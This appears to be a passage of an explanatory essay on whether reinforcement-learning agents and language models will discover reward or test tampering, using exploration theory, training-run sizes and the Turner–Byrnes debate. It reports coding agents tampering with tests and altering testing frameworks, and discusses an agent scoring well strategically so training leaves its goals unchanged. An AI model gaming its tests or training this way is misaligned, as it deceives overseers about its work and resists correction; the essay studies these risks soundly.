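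In a grid of $N$ rows, an agent that picks its actions at random opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$ per episode, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts this at about a million episodes for 20 rows and $10^{15}$ for 50. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann agents do no better, because the small penalty for going right makes it look like a mistake, so they move towards the chest only through random actions.

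Osband and colleagues compare this with what they call deep exploration, in which an agent accepts losses over several steps to reach a place where it can learn something. An optimistic agent, which assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has looked, goes right whenever it knows how. It learns at least one new square of the diagonal per episode, so it opens the chest within $N$ episodes. On a grid of 50 rows, it needs at most 50 episodes instead of $10^{15}$.

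Seeking information is not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Once such an agent has learned which action goes right from the first square, it stops going right, because doing so reduces its reward and teaches it nothing immediately. Osband and colleagues list its expected learning time as infinite. By the same reasoning, a parcel robot that sought information only from its next step might leave its station once to see what happens and then have no reason to leave again.

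### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case of random exploration failing on a long sequence is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward is a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the probability of getting the key as the product of the probabilities of climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, climbing down a second ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing up a third ladder. A player that takes uniformly random actions gets a reward about once in half a million steps.

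Counting every action as a separate step would make the odds look far worse. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the route to the key at about 70 decisions. The console accepts 18 commands, so if only one exact sequence of 70 worked, a random player would need about $10^{88}$ attempts. The player needs far fewer because many different sequences get it down a ladder. For the same reason, each step in the robot's sequence has to be something the robot cannot skip or do in another way. "Leave the station" is one step even if it takes several movements.

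*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, scored 0 on the game after training for 200 million frames with epsilon-greedy exploration. If each action lasts the usual four frames, that is 50 million actions, in which a uniformly random player would have collected about 100 rewards. So random play could reach the key. Either DQN's learned habits led it to the key less often than random play would have, or the few rewards it found weren't enough to change its behaviour.

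A simulated robot task matches the locked cabinet even more closely. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm with nine joints had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward.

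Researchers eventually solved *Montezuma's Revenge* by changing how the agent explored, not just by running the old methods for longer. One approach was to reward the agent for novelty. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) added a bonus that shrinks as the agent sees similar screens more often. Its agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, while most earlier agents had scored close to zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to imitate another whose parameters were random and fixed. It used the imitation error, which is high on unfamiliar screens, as the bonus. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and beat the average human score. Agents that received only the bonus, with no reward from the game, still found more than half the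 rooms.

Another approach was to let the agent keep its progress. Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and started their agent just in front of the key, where a single jump was enough to reach it. Once the agent reliably made that jump, they moved the starting point back to the ladder, then to the skull, and so on back to the beginning. They also tested the idea on a chain of $N$ states with two actions, one of which ends the attempt. Training time grew exponentially when the agent always started at the beginning, but only as $N^2$ when they moved the starting point backwards.

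Go-Explore, the method of Ecoffet and colleagues, needs no demonstration. It stores the situations the agent has reached, restores one of them in the simulator and explores from there. It averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 4,753 for an average human player, and it found ways to put the object on all four shelves in the robot task. Mhammedi and Cohan (*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, 2026) ran groups of simulated players and replaced those that died with copies of the highest scorer, breaking ties in favor of less familiar situations. They then trained agents on the best games, and these agents averaged 196,312 points.

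Both of these methods explore with random actions, but they avoid needing exponentially many tries because a player that fails doesn't have to repeat everything from the beginning. If the parcel robot could always restart from the furthest point it had reached, and took each needed action with probability 0.01, it would need about 100 tries for each of the five steps. The numbers of tries add up instead of multiplying, so it would need about 500 in all instead of ten billion.

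Lintunen and Machado shortened the sequence instead. Their agent learns skills such as moving right and climbing down a ladder, and it can choose a whole skill as a single action, so it can reach the key with a handful of decisions instead of about 70. Long sequences are still hard for agents that learn from a single game at a time. In another Atari game, *Pitfall!*, neither their agent nor the others they compared it with earned a positive score.

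### What the view has to assume

The methods that beat *Montezuma's Revenge* each gave the agent help that a plain epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann agent lacks. The odds in the table hold only if the robot gets no such help on its way to the cabinet.

The table's odds first assume that the robot chooses each action independently. The product formula allows the steps to depend on each other, since each factor is the probability of an action in the situation that earlier actions produced, but the table sets every factor to the same small number. If taking the key makes the robot much more likely to unlock the cabinet, the later factors are larger and the table understates the chance of the full sequence. If the robot has learned "open the cabinet" as a single skill, there are also fewer factors to multiply.

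The view also assumes that no step along the way earns a reward. If technicians sometimes rewarded the robot for fetching the key, it would learn to do so, and under epsilon-greedy exploration the probability of that step could rise from 0.01 to 0.91. The reward could be unrelated to the cabinet. For example, a designer might add a novelty bonus to help the robot find better ways of sorting, and the bonus would also reward it for opening a door it had never opened before.

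The view also depends on nobody having already taught the policy the sequence, directly or indirectly. The agents in the key-lock chain and Deep Sea start with no useful knowledge, and nothing they learn in one state carries over to another. A robot trained from scratch to sort parcels comes fairly close to this, but a robot first trained on recordings of technicians at work does not, because the recordings show the technicians opening the cabinet and pressing the button.

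Even when all of this holds, the proofs give only an expected waiting time and do not rule out tampering. The bound $t\,\varepsilon^N$ grows with every step of training, so a long sequence remains unlikely to be sampled only if training ends soon enough.

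## The view that enough training makes them near certain

If a robot has a one in ten billion chance of breaking in on each shift, it will probably do so eventually if it works enough shifts. Theorists have also proved that some agents will eventually find the most rewarding policy, however many steps it takes. The practical questions are how much training is enough and whether the odds stay the same while the agent learns.

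### What the convergence proofs require

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) sets out the conditions that Turner said real agents don't meet. For Q-learning, the only strong requirement on the agent's behavior during learning is that it keep trying every action in every state forever. Even an agent that always acts at random meets this requirement, and its estimates end up correct although it never uses them to choose actions.

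An agent that is meant to end up acting well must also explore less over time. Singh and colleagues call an agent "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if it tries every action infinitely often in each state it keeps returning to, while its choices approach always taking the action it rates best. They prove that a GLIE agent converges to the optimal policy under SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, rewards with finite variance, and a way to get from any state to any other. The learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that they add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number.

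If the parcel robot met all these conditions, it would learn to press the reset button with probability 1. A robot that stores its estimates in a neural network fails one of them. Developers also often train agents without infinite exploration. For example, Singh and colleagues mention that the best backgammon program of the time learned while always taking the move it rated best.

The theorem also sets no time limit, and the time needed can be extremely long. Under the earlier schedule $\varepsilon = 0.5/n$, which is GLIE, a robot with ten actions leaves its station on the $n$th shift with probability $0.05/n$. These probabilities add up to infinity, but so slowly that the expected number of departures reaches one only after about 270 million shifts. Taking the key follows the same schedule with its own visit count, so the robot needs about 270 million departures before it can be expected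 to have taken the key once. That many departures would require a number of shifts with more than two billion digits.

If the designers instead used a single $\varepsilon$ that shrank with the total number of shifts, even infinite training might not be enough. On shift $n$, the robot would leave and then take the key with probability $(0.05/n)^2$. These probabilities add up to about 0.004 over infinitely many shifts, so the robot would probably never hold the key.

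### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a similar result without assuming a finite number of states or an environment that restarts after each episode. The result is about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, with probability 1, the gap between the value of its behaviour and the best it could do from its current position shrinks to zero. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy this definition, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

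They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any way to destroy itself.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. The agent has access to an event if some recognizable situation recurs infinitely often and a computable plan of fixed length, started from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time, but it requires the situation to recur in a positive fraction of all time steps.

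The agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often from every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that it carried out some plan 1,000 times and then never again. Another environment could behave in exactly the same way, except that the 1,001st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience would be identical in both, so it would never make that attempt and would miss the best outcome, which contradicts the guarantee. If each attempt at the plan causes the event with probability at least $\delta$, the probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which goes to zero.

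Pressing the reset button is an event like any other. If technicians relock the cabinet every night, so that the same five-step plan is always available, a strongly asymptotically optimal robot will eventually press the button. It would do so even if the plan had 500 steps. If pressing the button brought nearly maximal reward forever, the No Heaven Assumption would fail, but the robot would still have to press the button, or find something equally good, to get close to the best available reward.

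Ordinary exploration methods don't give this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that an epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at time $t$ can fail to learn about features of its environment that appear only very rarely. An agent that weighs the value of exploring may deliberately stop. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1 forever. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. It gains by trying the uncertain action at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out.

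This fits Turner's expectation that a sensible agent won't try everything. The theorem shows that a designer cannot guarantee both that an agent will eventually be optimal in every computable environment and that it will never use an available way to tamper. It doesn't show that any trained agent has the first guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent without that guarantee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor and, in the limit, does at least as well as the mentor.

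### The chance of at least one success

For a finite training run, the argument needs only simple arithmetic. If each episode contains the tampering sequence with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ episodes miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. Setting this to 50% gives $N = \ln 2/p$, or about $0.69/p$. Setting it to 95% gives $N = \ln 20/p$, or about $3/p$. After $1/p$ episodes, when the expected number of successes is exactly one, the chance is 63%.

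With $p = 10^{-10}$, the epsilon-greedy robot needs 6.9 billion shifts for an even chance of a break-in and 30 billion for a 95% chance. Only about four times as many shifts are therefore needed to raise the chance from 50% to 95%, as the expected number of successes goes from 0.69 to 3. A run of ten million shifts has only a one in a thousand chance of a break-in.

Because training changes the policy, each episode $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, and the chance of at least one success is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This is close to 100% only if the $p_i$ add up to several expected successes, which eventually happens if $p_i$ never falls below some minimum, as with a fixed $\varepsilon$. But if training makes the policy more predictable and $p_i$ halves every thousand episodes, even an endless run would produce only as many expected successes as about 1,443 episodes at the original probability.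 Whether any amount of training is enough therefore depends on how fast exploration declines.

### How long a sequence a run can reach

The same arithmetic gives the longest sequence that a run should find. Suppose each of $k$ steps has probability $q$, so that $p = q^k$. The expected number of successes in $N$ episodes is $Nq^k$, and it equals one when

$$k = \frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/q)}$$

At $q = 0.01$, a billion episodes reach a sequence length of $20.7/4.6$, or 4.5 steps, so the run will probably find a four-step sequence and probably miss a five-step one.

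| Episodes | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| 1 million | 3.0 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| 1 billion | 4.5 | 9.0 | 29.9 |
| 1 trillion | 6.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| Extra training for one more step | 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |

Longer sequences require far more training. At $q = 0.01$, increasing training a thousandfold, from a million episodes to a billion, lengthens the sequence a developer can expect to reach by only one and a half steps. Raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.1 doubles the length without any more episodes. So although this view relies on the size of training runs, whether a run will find a ten-step sequence depends mostly on $q$.

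### Several chances in one episode

The chance of a break-in also grows with the number of moments at which the robot can set out, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-step shift. There may be several routes too, for example if the robot can use a spare key or force the door, and several targets, such as the counter, the sensor or the nightly report. With $M$ starting moments and $R$ combinations of route and target, each needing $k$ steps, the chance per episode is at most

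$$M \times R \times q^k$$

At $q = 0.01$, a thousand starting moments are worth one and a half extra steps, the same as a thousand times more training.

Microsoft AI (2026) found that coding agents have several routes of this kind. Its reinforcement learning tasks for the language model MAI-Thinking-1 include fixing software, where tests determine the reward. Reviewers found agents tampering with the tests. Before grading, the developers restored any test files the agent had changed, and they hid the tests it was supposed to pass. An agent could still alter the testing framework or change when two values count as equal, so closing one route removes only that route's term from the sum.

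Adding up the chances of each act of tampering overstates the chance that a shift includes any tampering when the acts tend to happen together. Suppose the robot opens the cabinet in one shift out of 100 million and then stands in front of it for 200 steps. The cabinet contains three things to tamper with, and the robot touches each with probability 0.01 per step. Adding these chances over 200 steps and three things gives six expected acts of tampering for each opened cabinet, or six per 100 million shifts. But at most one shift in 100 million can include any tampering, because the cabinet stays closed in the others.

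Attempts that start at different moments can also overlap. A robot halfway to the cabinet cannot also set out from its station, so a shift of 1,000 steps has fewer than 1,000 separate opportunities. Routes count only if the robot can complete them, so a route that relies on a spare key doesn't count if the key doesn't fit the lock.

A similar error can arise across episodes. Designers might think it equally likely that their robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering per shift and that it has no chance at all, perhaps because the cabinet is out of reach. The average is one in two million. Putting this average into the formula for ten million shifts gives a chance of over 99%, but the right answer is about 50%, because more shifts make no difference if the robot can't reach the cabinet.

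### How many attempts developers run

Published figures for language models give an idea of $N$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one of the larger training runs for which exact numbers are available. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

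For a more recent model, NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* reports more than 1.2 million rollouts across 21 environment configurations. At the 4,096 rollouts per step set in NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, 1.2 million would take about 300 steps. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained across about 120,000 environments. Microsoft AI gives no total but says its runs typically produce far more than a million successful attempts. It sampled up to 128 attempts per problem.

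The largest figure comes from MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the system behind the model M2.5 and reports throughput "on the order of millions of samples" per day. At three million a day, a month of training would produce 90 million samples, though one long agent episode may count as several samples. Robot training can be much smaller, as in *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), where a model that plans a robot's actions learned from 2,304 episodes over six rounds.

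The next table applies the length formula to these runs, with one opportunity per rollout.

| Run | Rollouts | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot planner | 2,304 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash coding agent | about 120,000 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 16.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.2 million | 3.0 | 6.1 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 3.4 | 6.7 | 22.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, one month at 3 million a day | 90 million | 4.0 | 8.0 | 26.4 |

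The largest of these runs is about 39,000 times the size of the smallest, but at $q = 0.01$ it reaches only 2.3 steps further. None of them would be expected to find the five-step route to the cabinet. With as many shifts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had rollouts, the robot would have about one chance in 1,900 of a break-in. If it could set out at any of 1,000 separate moments in each shift, the chance would rise to 41%. If there were also 20 such routes that don't share steps, a break-in would be almost certain, even with the same number of shifts.

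These totals also include many rollouts that offer no opportunity to tamper. Microsoft AI's longest run trained the model on questions it answers in a single turn, with no software repository to edit. If only one of Nemotron's 21 configurations had a loophole, and each got an equal share of the rollouts, the model could find it in only about 57,000 rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times on average, so it would have had about 26 chances to find a loophole that existed in just one question.

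Some developers also discard some of their samples. Microsoft AI trains on a problem only if between 10% and 80% of the attempts at it earn a reward. If a hack is the only attempt out of 128 to earn a reward, it would not enter training.

Truncation can set $p$ to zero, and then the size of the run doesn't matter. Microsoft AI used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.97 and also removed the excluded tokens from the training calculation. The researchers found that a higher threshold improved exploration but required more computation. *AgenticRoboRL* used no truncation, so every token kept some chance of being sampled, even though the number of episodes was small.

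If taking one step makes the next more likely, the table of runs understates what a model can reach, as does the earlier table of odds.

### Why tests can miss a small probability

Designers might try to show before training that $p$ is too small to matter by running $n$ test episodes. The probability of seeing no tampering is $(1-p)^n$, which is below 5% if $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. If they see none, they can therefore be 95% confident that $p is at most about $3/n$, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

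If 10,000 test episodes show no tampering, $p$ could still be 0.0003, which would mean about 1,600 instances of tampering in a run of 5.3 million rollouts. With only 1,000 such episodes, there could be about 16,000 instances. To be 95% confident that training will produce no more than one instance on average, the designers would need three times as many test episodes as training episodes, all without tampering. Training also changes the policy, so the results of even a very large test may no longer apply after a few hundred updates.

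Designers who know the sequence can estimate its probability by testing each step separately. They can place the robot at its station, then beside the key, then at the locked cabinet, and so on, and measure how often it takes the next needed action. A step with probability 0.01 takes only a few thousand tries to measure fairly well. Multiplying the results for five such steps gives an estimate of $10^{-10}$, which would take tens of billions of shifts to measure directly. However, this estimate covers only the route the designers thought of.

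Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer another way to get more information from a small test. They tried to use hundreds or thousands of test queries to predict whether a language model would do something harmful after release, when it might receive billions. They measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether the behaviour occurred. They could often calculate this from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce the response.

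Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they extrapolated how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-b}$$

with constants $C$ and $b$ that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that $Q$ is one in a million for $n = 100$ and one in 100,000 for $n = 1{,}000$. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. The method predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase, which brings $-\ln Q$ to about 8.0 at $n = 100{,}000$. The worst query in 100,000 would then have about one chance in 3,000 of producing the behaviour, although a test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have looked clean.

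The researchers tried this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time.

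They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response. This chance follows the at-least-once formula, with a different $p_i$ for each query. It could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce a harmful response. They tested forecasts for up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on tests of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so the forecasts are better for judging the scale of a risk than its exact size.

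Applying the method to tampering would take some care because training changes the model with every update, whereas Jones and colleagues kept the model fixed and drew the test queries and later queries from the same source. They also studied single responses and multiple-choice questions rather than long episodes with tools. Because the fit uses only the ten highest values, it can miss a rare kind of task that none of the test queries resembles. Designers could repeat the forecast at intervals during training, but each forecast would assume that the policy does not change afterward.

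## The view that pretrained models do not explore step by step at random

The parcel robot's one in ten billion odds come from multiplying five probabilities of 0.01. A language model also chooses its actions at random, but from probabilities it learned from text before reinforcement learning began. Each token it writes also changes the probabilities of the next one. The odds of tampering may therefore depend mostly on how often the model sets out to tamper, and much less on how many steps tampering takes.

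### Each token depends on the ones before

If a model answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the probability of that response is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{h-1})$$

As with the robot, this product is correct as long as each factor is the probability of a step given the earlier steps. Taking the key by accident does not make an epsilon-greedy robot more likely to unlock the cabinet, because that would take another accident. But a language model that has just written that it could change the expected value in the test file is quite likely to open that file next.

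Counting tokens gives meaningless odds even for a short file edit. Suppose the edit takes 40 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. A program that chose tokens uniformly at random would produce the edit once in $10^{200}$ attempts on average. It would produce an honest bug fix of the same length just as rarely, yet a good coding model might write that fix on its first try.

Suppose instead that 34 of the 40 tokens are almost determined by the ones before, with probability 0.995 each, and the other six have probability 0.3 each. The edit then has a probability of about 0.0006, or one in 1,600. These figures are invented, but the share of near-certain tokens, 85%, is at the top of the 68% to 85% range measured in the training runs mentioned earlier. One in 1,600 is also an underestimate of the chance that the model makes this change, because it covers only one exact wording. The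 model could make the same change with a different command or comment, so the probabilities of all the versions should be added together.

Much of a model's uncertainty is about wording. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in the model Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems had low entropy, and that the minority with high entropy often led to different lines of reasoning. However, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning role. Many of the others could change the phrasing or a calculation without changing the approach. A long response may contain only a few decisions that matter, though neither paper counted the decisions in an act of tampering.

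### Taking up a plan and carrying it out

If a model tampers only when it has a plan to do so, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P = \Pr(\text{plan}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(a_i \mid \text{plan}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model starts a tampering plan once in 10,000 rollouts and then completes each of 20 steps with probability 0.9. Once started, the plan succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so the model tampers in about one in 82,000 rollouts. If a model instead took each of the 20 steps independently with probability 0.01, the chance would be $10^{-40}$ per rollout. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, the model that plans would tamper about 65 times on average if its probabilities stayed fixed and every rollout offered the opportunity. The model that takes steps independently would almost certainly never tamper.

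The next table keeps the chance of taking up the plan at one in 10,000 and varies the rest.

| Chance of completing each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 0.8 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 700 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in $10^{19}$ |

A plan's length hardly matters if the model almost never fails a step. But if the model fails each step half the time, completing a 20-step plan is as unlikely as the robot's five-step break-in. So this view holds only if the model can carry out the steps reliably as well as think of the plan. The model is more likely to complete the plan if it can notice a failed step and try again, and less likely if it reconsiders halfway.

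Multiplying the frequencies of the individual actions in ordinary rollouts would greatly underestimate the chance of completing the plan. If the 20 actions occur only as part of the plan, each appears in at most one rollout in 10,000, and the product is less than $10^{-80}$. The true chance is much higher, one in 82,000, because the rare actions nearly all occur in the same rollouts.

This also complicates the step-by-step test that designers could use on the parcel robot. If they start a language model at a test file without the reasoning that would have led it there, they measure how often a model with no plan edits the file. They need to include the plan in the model's earlier text and separately estimate how often the model would write such a plan.

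### Coverage

Theorists use the word "coverage" for how much probability a starting model already gives to good responses. "Good" here means highly rewarded, so if a grader rewards tampering, tampering counts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\bar\pi(y\mid x)}$$

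where $\bar\pi$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy when training penalizes distance from the starting model, as in the formula given earlier. A large $C$ means poor coverage, because the best policy relies on some response that the starting model rarely gives. Roughly, $C$ is the number of responses someone would have to draw from the starting model before a highly rewarded one turned up by chance.

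For example, suppose tampering gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the penalty has strength $\alpha = 0.05$. If the starting model tampers with probability 0.000012, the best policy tampers more than 99.9% of the time, and $C$ is about 82,000.

Foster and colleagues prove that, on the hardest problems of the kind they study, an algorithm that doesn't score a large share of all possible responses has to generate at least on the order of

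$$\min\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\alpha}\}$$

responses, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This simple form holds when the model has enough adjustable parameters. In the proof, one hidden response earns the high reward. The algorithm can search through settings of the model's parameters until one makes that response likely, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of parameters. Or it can keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ tries.

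The exponential term reflects the penalty, which stops even the best policy from making any response more than $e^{R_{\max}/\alpha}$ times as likely as it was at the start. In the example this factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If tampering took twenty independent steps, each with probability 0.01, the starting model would tamper with probability $10^{-40}$ and the best policy with probability at most about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. A model trained this way would practically never tamper, even if training worked perfectly.

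The bound applies to the number of responses an algorithm generates, which can be much larger than the number it scores. Foster and colleagues discuss an algorithm called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploration and can learn from a modest number of scored responses even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to do its calculations efficiently. They call common methods such as PPO passive because these methods sample from the current model and have no mechanism for seeking out new behaviour. For one passive method, the number of scored responses also has to grow with $C$.

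Coverage can be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. The best policy might make each token at most twice as likely as the starting model does, yet make a whole response of $H$ tokens $2^H$ times as likely. With an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the coverage of single tokens. It samples continuations of partial responses, so it resembles the robot that could restart from its furthest point. Training that starts every rollout from the prompt lacks this advantage.

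These proofs apply to simplified models in which training adjusts only something like the network's last layer. They still support part of each side's case. A response with poor coverage is about as hard to find as the pessimistic multiplication suggests, but a long response doesn't necessarily have poor coverage.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give evidence for this last point. They study Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scorer picks the best one. They measure the model's coverage by how often a response from a policy that already gives good responses is at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model. Best-of-N works well exactly when this is rare. In experiments on a graph puzzle, a standard measure of the model's total error grew in proportion to the length of the response, but coverage at the end of training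 didn't get worse with length.

Their theory gives much weaker guarantees for behaviour that is rare in the training data. If 10% of the relevant responses in the data are correct, their bound on the failure rate is ten times the coverage error for the data as a whole. By the same reasoning, if one response in a million involves tampering, the bound is a million times the coverage error. A model can therefore cover its training data very well while giving almost no probability to some kind of tampering, and truncated sampling can reduce that probability to zero. Whether a model will find a tampering sequence depends on its own probabilities, which researchers have to measure.

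### What Turner changed his mind about

When Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022, he was thinking mainly of agents that learn from scratch, like the trash-collecting robot. He argued that if an agent was going to make reward its main goal, it would probably have to start doing so early in training. But early in training it wouldn't know what reward was, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He asked why an agent would think about whether putting trash away leads to reward, rather than whether it leads to the wall being blue.

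Turner withdrew this argument in December 2025. He wrote that he hadn't fully understood that language models begin reinforcement learning already "literate". Pretraining has taught them what reward is and exposed them to text about agents that seek it, so they can produce thoughts about seeking reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He also worried that a model might have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always pursue reward, and then act it out because it classifies itself as a smart AI. He thought developers could also easily make a model prioritize reward by telling it to.

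For these reasons Turner now considers it more likely that a model will come to pursue reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce such a model spontaneously. The prediction would fail only if someone published a system that chose a higher reward signal over completing its task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function, and its behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximize reward. Turner makes a second prediction about whether any such behaviour would persist without the influence of what the model had read about AI.

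Turner's prediction is about what a model reliably prefers, so it has little bearing on the chance of a single success. A model that tampered in one rollout out of 82,000 would be far below his 70% threshold, but the learning algorithm could still reinforce that one success. He also treats hard-coding the answers to a test as a separate problem, since a model can do that without having reward as a goal or tampering with the process that computes reward.

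### Foreseeing what tampering would do

Knowing about reward might also make a model less likely to tamper, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Turner's 2022 essay. Designers will presumably build agents that think ahead before they explore, so that they don't, for example, drop an anvil on their own heads. The same foresight would let an agent predict that it would get addicted to cocaine and decline to try it.

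Byrnes imagined an agent whose early rewards closely track how well it does its task. It might come to want to complete the task, to get reward, or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. If it mostly wants to complete the task and is smart enough to understand its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where reward no longer tracks how well it does the task, because learning from them would change what it wants. Turner expected his trash-collecting robot to avoid the reward button for the same reason, and thought this would hold for most goals an agent might have.

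In the plan calculation, this would make the model less likely to adopt the plan without making it any worse at the steps. If the chance of adopting the plan fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the expected number of successes in 5.3 million rollouts would fall from 65 to less than 0.01.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to care about its task instead of reward. He thought this would happen only if the task and reward were perfectly aligned in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied with the example of an agent that settles on its goal early, while the task and reward still match well. Another commenter added that an agent could learn goals other than reward before training converged, even without deliberately avoiding anything.

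A further reply distinguished two kinds of environment. In the first, reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme situations, such as when the agent has seized control of the reward. The reply considered avoidance plausible there. In the second, small mismatches are everywhere. For instance, an agent trained on human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed that this favours reward-seeking, other things being equal, but said that details of the training method, such as regularization, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. The parcel robot with its locked cabinet is in the first kind of environment, while a coding model whose tests are often a little wrong is closer to the second.

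Foresight can also give an agent a reason to collect the reward. One commenter asked about an agent that wants raspberries and knows that training will reward it for picking blueberries. It might avoid blueberries so that it doesn't learn to want them, or it might pick them to score well, so that training leaves its desire for raspberries unchanged. Byrnes thought the answer depended on how the agent learns. An agent that keeps learning as it acts, as people do, has a reason to avoid blueberries. If training instead compares whole episodes and favours the policies that scored best, the agent has a reason to pick them. Language-model training usually scores whole rollouts, but each update also strengthens particular habits within the model, so it's hard to say which case fits.

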